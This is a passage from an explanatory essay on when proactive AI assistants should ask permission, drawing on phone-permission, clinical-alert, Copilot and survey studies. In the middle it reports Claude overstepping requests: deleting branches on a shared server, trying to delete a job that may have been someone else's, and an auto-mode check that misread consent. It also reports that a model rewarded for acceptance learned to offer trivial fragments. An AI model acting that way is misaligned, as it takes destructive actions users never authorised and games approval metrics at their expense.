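Anthropic chose to make permission requests rarer for everyone. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans, then announced in October 2026 that it would extend it to most Claude apps. Auto mode suspends any permission rule broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. When an automated check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Ordinary permission requests return if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.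 The number of people who stay in auto mode won't measure how many prefer it, because many people never change a default.

### How well one answer predicts the next

An assistant that treats a single yes as standing permission assumes that the user would keep saying yes. Phones have worked this way for years. iPhones, and Android phones since version 6, ask the user the first time an app requests a certain kind of data, such as the phone's location, and apply the answer to the app's later requests.

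Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how often this first answer agrees with later ones. They modified the Android phones of 131 people, each of whom took part for more than 20 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the person would have allowed an app's recent use of sensitive data. The researchers then compared each person's first answer about an app and a kind of data with their later answers about the same combination.

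| Participants | Share of the group | Median agreement with the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nearly the same answer every time | 53% | 93.3% |
| Gave mixed answers | 47% | 64.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% |

Wijesekera and colleagues put people in the first group if they allowed or refused at least 90% of all requests. Almost any method would predict those people's answers, so the 93.3% is less impressive than it looks. For the other half of the participants, a standing permission based on the first answer would have been wrong about a third of the time. The median participant overall would have had 6.6% of decisions wrongly allowed and 5.0% wrongly blocked. Wijesekera and colleagues also report that in *Android Permissions Remystified*, a one-week study of 36 people they published in 2015, asking only on first use failed to meet people's expectations more than half the time.

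People who gave mixed answers were influenced by context, such as whether the app was on the screen when it used the data. Yet asking separately about visible and hidden apps took about 16 questions per person instead of 12 and didn't improve predictions of later answers. A statistical model did better by combining each person's early answers with those of the other participants. After 12 questions, it predicted later answers with a median accuracy of 96.8%. But the model had low confidence in some decisions for 10 of the 131 people, all with mixed answers, and its median accuracy for these 10 was only 60%. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest asking such people fewer questions and accepting more errors, because further answers may not help.

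Many of the questions were unnecessary for people who nearly always gave the same answer. A model that asked new users nothing and predicted their answers from habits such as how they browsed the web and locked their phones was 93% accurate for this group, but only 56% accurate for people with mixed answers. An assistant should therefore direct most of its questions to users whose first few answers differ. If Ines allows one move and refuses the next, the assistant has reason to find out why before it asks for a standing permission.

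Participants in the Android study refused 60% of requests, while Claude Code users refused 3%. The Android participants' answers had no effect on the phone, so refusing didn't stop any app from working. A developer who refuses one of Claude's commands usually interrupts a job they assigned. When an assistant starts things unprompted, Ines can say no without losing anything she asked for, so the assistant should expect more refusals than Claude Code gets, and the approvals it gets should be more informative.

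Records from doctors and nurses show that people who accept a suggestion once may refuse it the next time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed three and a half years of alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Some were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and these often came up again for the same patient within a year. Clinicians accepted 48% of the repeats when they had accepted the first reminder, four times the 12% they accepted when they had overridden it. Even so, they turned down slightly more than half of the repeats that followed a yes.

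Some of those refusals probably followed from the earlier yes, because a patient who has had a vaccination doesn't need another. Ines could likewise approve moving her check-in to Friday and then refuse to move it again because the first move was enough. The assistant should check what has changed since her first answer before it decides that she is unpredictable.

The phone and clinic records measure whether people wanted the same outcome again. Someone who said yes every time might still have objected if the phone or the medical software had stopped asking.

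### Attention over months

Clinicians' attention to alerts faded more slowly than that of people in the pop-up experiments, who stopped reading within minutes. Embi and Leonard, in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), followed 178 physicians who got alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% per period and was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the rate started at about 50% and each period lasted two weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as weekly, but that can't be right if each fall was 2.7% of the previous level, because the rate would have ended below 20%. A fall every two weeks gives 31%.

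In their own records, Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in acceptance as alerts got older. Of the six new reminders they could follow for at least six months, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and clinicians may have accepted it less often late in the season because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out a slow decline like the one Embi and Leonard found.

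The number of reminders seemed to matter more. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer reminders.

If the extra reminders cause the entire 30% drop, the total number accepted is proportional to $n\times0.7^n$, where $n$ is the number of reminders per visit. The total rises until $n$ is 3 and then falls. A fourth reminder would reduce it by about 7%, because the clinician would ignore more of the first three. In these records, the median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit.

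The calculation may exaggerate the harm. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders, and clinicians who got more reminders tended to have sicker patients. The model adjusted for how many conditions the patients had, but probably not for everything that made their visits more demanding. Clinicians may also have had good reasons to override a reminder, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove they missed something important. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should limit how many things it asks Ines at once and avoid repeating a question she has already answered. It gives less reason to worry about a useful question just because she has seen it for months.

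### Suggestions that people ignore

Programmers who use coding assistants react to large numbers of suggestions. GitHub Copilot, for example, shows proposed code in gray when the programmer pauses. The programmer can press a key to accept it, and if they keep typing instead, Copilot records a rejection. The logs show the same rejection whether the programmer disliked the suggestion or never looked at it.

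Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied two weeks of ordinary work by 535 people at Microsoft. They saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. Mozannar and colleagues wanted Copilot to hide suggestions that would take more time than they saved. In their model, it should hide a suggestion if the probability of acceptance is below

$$P^*=\frac{\text{time to check it}+\text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code}-\text{time to edit the suggestion}}$$

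Suppose a programmer waits 1 second for a suggestion and spends 4 seconds checking it. Writing the code themselves would take 30 seconds, and fixing an accepted suggestion would take 5. Then $P^*$ is (1 + 4)/(30 − 5), or 20%, so Copilot should show the suggestion only if the programmer is at least 20% likely to accept it.

The researchers couldn't apply the formula directly, because their best estimate from the logs explained only 13% of the variation in how long people spent checking. They predicted acceptance instead. In a test on past data, their method could have hidden 53% of suggestions, of which people had rejected 91%. The acceptance rate for the remaining suggestions would have been about 38%, compared with 22.5% for all of them. But the method would also have hidden a fifth of the suggestions that people had accepted, so an assistant can raise its acceptance rate a lot while withholding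 help that people want. A more cautious setting would have hidden 25% of suggestions and lost only about 6% of the accepted ones.

Whether people accept a suggestion depends in large part on what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their work and labeled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, such as thinking or looking something up. A model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. If Ines ignores a suggestion, the assistant could learn more about why from what she was doing, such as writing an email, than from the suggestion itself.

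Mozannar and colleagues also found a problem with rewarding acceptance. They took 164 programming problems, cut each correct solution off at every possible point, and had a model trained on people's reactions choose the version most likely to be accepted. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, it often chose a fragment. For more than 60 problems, its choice came from the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was just the first word or symbol. This bias toward fragments may partly reflect the kinds of suggestions Copilot had shown people.

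An assistant that tried to maximize Ines's approvals could develop a similar habit. It would keep its acceptance rate high by offering to file newsletters and accept meetings she obviously wants, and by never offering to take over a whole chore.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested larger suggestions during five days of professional developers' normal work. Their assistant offered to improve code after a developer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), gave the AI an unclear instruction, or declined an edit it had proposed. Fifteen developers completed the study's surveys, and the assistant made 229 offers.

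Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed unclear instructions, and 31% of the 39 that came after they declined an edit from the AI. They dismissed 62% of these last offers, and one developer compared them to an advertisement. Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome suggestions at natural boundaries in their work and resent them in the middle of a task. But the offers after unclear instructions also came in the middle of a task, and with so few of them, the gap between 46% and 52% could easily be chance. The results are better evidence against following a refusal with another offer than against interrupting in general.

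Opening an offer also does not mean accepting it. Only 27% of the developers considered the suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The share of offers they opened stayed steady over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, so the people most annoyed by the offers may have dropped out of the data.

Before the main study, Kuo and colleagues tested an early version with seven developers, who often rejected a suggestion because they had moved on to another task. In the main study, one developer found it annoying to close the assistant's dialogs, but also wanted it to take a failed edit straight to the AI chat "without even asking me". An assistant that learned only from this developer's dismissals would have taken less initiative, even though they wanted it to act without asking when an edit failed.

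### What happens when an assistant oversteps

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where Claude took initiative that the user didn't intend. In one, a user asked it to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. Claude deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user told it to cancel "my job", and Claude looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Both users had asked for something, so an assistant can overreach while carrying out a request as well as when it starts work unprompted.

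The article on how Anthropic built auto mode describes a test of whether the mode's automated check could stop such actions. The company collected 52 real cases in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

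In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, it treated a general instruction to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", and reports that it couldn't fix the problem by rewording the check's instructions without losing more than it gained.

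Anthropic also compared serious harm with and without auto mode. A model graded harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A score of 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm of at least 7 in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

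These rates cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions never get flagged, so they don't measure harm in ordinary use. They also may not show that auto mode is safer. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each involve a serious incident. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all those with incidents, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% although the harm is the same. Auto mode was also opt-in at the time, and people may have used it for different work. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the modes at random and count harm in all sessions. But the comparison does show that serious unrequested harm occurs in sessions where a person is supposed to approve each action.

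### What dots and Muse ask first

Consumer assistants have mostly started out cautious. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that dots have built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and that users can add their own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information also go through an automatic review, and that the dot leaves some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, to the user. So OpenAI combines standing permissions with an automated check, much as Anthropic does, but keeps certain actions off limits to the dot whatever the user has approved.

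Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users have to approve each purchase a dot makes with a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, and that Muse works similarly. Completing such a check by accident is harder than clicking a button by accident. But a fingerprint shows only that Ines is present, not that she has read the price, and she could learn to give it as automatically as she clicks "approve".

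At a conference in October 2026, OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said that people had criticized the very conservative initial settings, under which dots constantly asked for permission, and that the company would adjust them (Chaco Prensa, *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots*, 2026). These complaints show that the requests burdened some users, but not which actions those users would let dots take without asking. OpenAI could respond by letting dots do more without approval, or by making the requests fewer and better timed. Embiricos also described an early version that gave a reminder of a meeting only three minutes before it started. Someone who dismissed that reminder might still have welcomed one an hour earlier.

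Suggestions let dots show initiative without doing anything irreversible. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots at OpenAI, has one that learned his family's tastes and now suggests an outing every Sunday without being asked. If the family goes, the dot can learn something about where they like to spend Sundays, but not whether Ahmed would like it to buy the tickets.

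Users may also find it hard to correct what a dot has concluded about them. Search Engine Journal reports that they can change its written rules but, as of September 30, 2026, couldn't view or edit its individual memories. They could only reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. If Ines's dot wrongly took a string of quick approvals to mean that she wanted more initiative, she might not find out until it acted on that conclusion.

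## Surveys and hypothetical choices: what people say they would allow

Ines's assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking her, before it has done anything, how much initiative she wants. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, can't lead to overreach, and can cover actions that would be too risky to try. But Ines has to predict how she would react to an assistant she has hardly used.

In *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems*, Meurisch, Mihale-Wilson and colleagues (2020) tried to make such questions less hypothetical by tracking participants automatically and sending them survey questions when something in their situation triggered one. They collected 3,168 answers from 272 people, about 12 each, and found that the initiative people expected depended on who they were and on their situation. Asking on the spot probably makes the answers more realistic, but it also interrupts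 people as much as any other pop-up.

According to *The New Social Image* (2026), Meurisch and colleagues divided assistants into reactive (waiting for a command), proactive and autonomous. These classes are too coarse for Ines's assistant, because if she said she wanted a proactive one, she might mean one that suggests moving the check-in or one that moves it.

People often like the general idea of an assistant that speaks first. In the online survey *May I Interrupt?*, participants rated eight scenarios in which a smart speaker started the conversation. Their ratings were surprisingly positive, although some participants worried about privacy. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) reports earlier findings that users usually want to keep control and prefer an assistant that starts with little initiative and takes more as they get used to it.

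### Hints, comments and bus times

More recent surveys and interviews asked about particular kinds of help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, 2026) surveyed 330 students at three secondary schools in China about AI tutors for mathematics. One question was what a tutor should do if it could detect that a student was stuck.

| Preferred behavior | Share of students |
|---|---|
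| Give small hints first, then more help if needed | 52.4% |
| Help only on request | 24.2% |
| Offer reminders or help unprompted | 20.3% |
| Never step in | 3.0% |

So nearly three-quarters would accept some unrequested help. The 3.0% understates the opposition, because the students who chose "only on request" didn't want the tutor to step in either. The answers also depended on the situation, with 73.7% wanting help when they got stuck partway through a problem but only 23.0% when they were distracted. Most (74.5%) would let a tutor use their problem-solving steps, but only 34.8% would let it use information about whether they were paying attention. A user who welcomes initiative may therefore object to the monitoring that makes it possible.

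Most of the students (65.6%) preferred a hint from a tutor, and only 13.9% most wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand. A stuck student may not be able to say what the problem is, so a clarifying question can be hard to answer. But students have a reason to prefer hints that doesn't apply to Ines, because they are supposed to learn to solve the problem themselves. She may be happy to stop thinking about her calendar.

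In *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026), ten people with computer science degrees tried an assistant that took much more initiative. They played a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, and the assistant commented every time they linked two pieces on the board. Players could turn the comments off, but at least five minimized the assistant or stopped using it. In interviews, four complained about the interruptions. One said it gave feedback before they had finished making a change.

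Several of the players who complained valued the same explanations when they asked for them. A log of ignored comments wouldn't have shown this. The amount of help they wanted also changed during the game. One player said a hint was enough that day because they were so close to a solution, but they would need a full explanation if they were far from one.

In *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), twenty people used smart glasses or a chest camera to record 92 hours of daily activities such as commuting and shopping. They marked the points in the recordings when they would have wanted help, then rated help that several systems had generated for those situations. Participants disliked systems that often asked whether they needed help, and preferred concrete information such as a bus arrival time or a discount.

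This is evidence against vague offers, but not against permission requests. Showing someone a bus time is only a suggestion. Ines would probably also prefer "Tomasz is free on Friday at eleven" to "Would you like help with your calendar?", but that doesn't mean she wants the assistant to move the meeting. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that people prefer subtle or permission-seeking cues when an assistant interrupts a task.

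### Judging requests from an imaginary assistant

Researchers need many answers from each person to test whether an assistant can learn that person's rules from a few. In their study of data-access permissions, Wu and colleagues had each participant judge 20 scenarios. In one, the imaginary assistant needed a Social Security number to retrieve last year's tax filing. A scenario could involve several kinds of data, and participants chose one of the four answers for each kind.

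To make participants careful, the researchers began with questions about privacy, warned in every scenario that the assistant might request too much, and included unnecessary data in a quarter of the scenarios. Even so, participants shared the unnecessary data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary.

On average, 33.8% of answers were "always" and 10.7% were "never". The other 55.5% left the decision for next time, similar to Yan's experiment, where most of the rules were "ask". "Always" was most common for entertainment (55.6%) and least common for finance (22.2%), but answers also varied within these areas. Within entertainment, participants chose "always" for 68.3% of requests from a music app but only 34.4% of requests from a web search tool.

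Many participants were more consistent than these averages suggest. About 85% either allowed every request about entertainment or refused every one. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were this consistent. If Ines lets the assistant use her music history, the assistant can fairly safely guess that she will share her taste in films, but it can't infer from her sharing a travel destination that she would share her passport.

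### How many answers the model needed

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's decisions. They gave a language model the person's age group, education, gender, experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and earlier decisions. They also used collaborative filtering, a method from recommendation systems that finds people who gave similar answers and checks what they decided about the new request. The language model combined all this to predict "allow" or "deny" and gave a confidence level for its prediction.

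The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Wu and colleagues divided each person's scenarios into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from those in the other four. They also tested the model with only part of this history. Each row of the table gives the number of earlier scenarios as a range because some people had more usable answers than others. The two approximate accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

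| Earlier scenarios the model could use | Accuracy | Refusals it wrongly predicted as "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | About 82% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | About 84% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

People allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test, so a program that always predicted "allow" would have been slightly more accurate than the model was with no history. But that program would have got every refusal wrong, whereas the model got about 31% of them wrong. Knowing someone's age and attitude to privacy therefore helped the model avoid unwanted sharing, but not enough to replace asking them.

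The first few scenarios helped most. The next few raised accuracy by about 4 points, and each later batch by less than 2. People gave more than one answer per scenario, and the average person in the test made about 42 usable decisions. An assistant that got a single yes or no from each scenario would probably learn more slowly.

The assistant could stop asking once its predictions are accurate enough for the action in question. In the example of Omar and Lena, it needed to be more than 93.3% sure to move a check-in without asking, and 95% sure for the email to the client. The model was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. If its "allow" predictions were as accurate as the rest, that would be just enough for the check-in but not for the email. The model was right about 82% of the time on the other three-quarters of requests, so the assistant should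 keep asking for those. Wu and colleagues likewise propose leaving uncertain decisions to the user.

The stopping point also varies between people and kinds of data. The model averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one person whose answers differed greatly between areas of life, it was right only 49% of the time. Its accuracy was 92% on requests from calendar tools but 59.1% on payment details. For payment details, it wrongly predicted a refusal for 87.5% of the requests that people allowed. Ines's assistant might be able to stop asking about her calendar after a few scenarios but need to keep asking about payments indefinitely.

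The assistant could measure its accuracy by predicting each of the user's answers before she gives it. Even with no mistakes, it would need 44 predictions to be 95% sure that its accuracy was above 93.3%. To stop sooner, it would have to rely partly on how accurate its predictions had been for other people.

### The answers left out of the test

Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers in this test and left out every "ask me next time" answer. Omar would answer "always", while Lena, who wants to share the data but decide each time, would answer "yes, but ask me next time". The test therefore shows how well the model could distinguish Omar from someone who refuses, but not how well it could distinguish Omar from Lena.

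This makes a large difference for work calendars, where "always" was slightly less common than "ask me next time". If the model predicts "allow" equally often for both groups, at most 48% of its "allow" predictions would be for people who wanted no further questions. If people felt the same way about moving check-ins, acting on such a prediction would be worth −5.6 in the example of Omar and Lena, compared with 8 for asking. A model could also learn to predict the "ask me next time" answers, but Wu and colleagues didn't report results for a model that does this.

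Even a model that predicted all four answers perfectly would only predict what people say they would allow. Nobody in the study found out that an assistant had shared their data without asking. The model predicted hypothetical answers from other hypothetical answers the same person gave in the same session, which took about 18 minutes. To learn whether people who answer "always" mean it, researchers would have to let an assistant act on that answer and record how people react.

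### When people misjudge what they want

Hypothetical answers have no consequences, so people may say they would allow more than they actually would. But they can also ask for too little. Yang and colleagues report that someone might not say they want a reminder to get up and move, but then find it acceptable when they see it. Nine in ten of their participants had never used a proactive assistant, so most had little experience to base their wishes on.

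The assistant people try first can also affect what they say they want. *ArticulatePro* (2024) compared two assistants for exploring climate data, one of which made suggestions unprompted. None of the participants who started with this proactive assistant wanted to continue with it. Those who started with the other found it easier to switch, and some preferred the proactive assistant at the end. Yet people who started with the proactive assistant seemed more open to what it produced, while some who used it second had already worked out their own way of doing the task. Interviewing participants and observing what they accepted might therefore have led to opposite conclusions about who wanted more initiative.

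A general question can also miss differences that matter to the user. A participant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) liked unrequested suggestions about phrasing but felt that unrequested ideas about themes invaded their "territory". Some of Yang and colleagues' participants wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for everyday shopping. Neither preference would fit on a scale from "less proactive" to "more proactive".

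A bad experience may also change the answer. Wu and colleagues found that 17.2% of participants never chose "always" for ordinary requests, compared with 25.6% for requests that included unnecessary data. They conclude that an agent's mistakes make people less willing to grant permissions. However, the mistake was part of the request, so some people may just have objected to the unnecessary data. There were also fewer of these requests, so participants had fewer chances to choose "always". The reaction would probably be much stronger if an assistant had really sent Ines's passport to the wrong company.

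### Why ask anyway

Despite these problems, the assistant can use a survey to ask about the standing rule directly, instead of inferring it from ordinary approvals. Ines can also answer a questionnaire when it suits her, perhaps on her first evening, without interrupting an email or holding up a task. Most of BusyBody's users said they would prefer a short training period to questions that never stopped. The assistant could ask about a few specific actions, chosen so that her answers are likely to settle many others, and leave the rest until they come up.

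Rules that people write themselves can work well for suggestions, where mistakes do little harm. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers defined the situations in which they wanted unrequested help. In daily diaries, they rated the help 8.11 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.85 for timeliness. They judged its timing mainly by whether it followed their rules. Because these writers had used the system, their ratings are better evidence than preferences stated in advance.

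Surveys can also show how many people are like Omar and how many are like Lena, which simulated users can't. A user can give permission by answering a question, but a prediction isn't permission, so the assistant can use its predictions to decide which standing permission to propose. Ines may not react the way her answer suggests, so the assistant should still report the first few moves and make them easy to undo.
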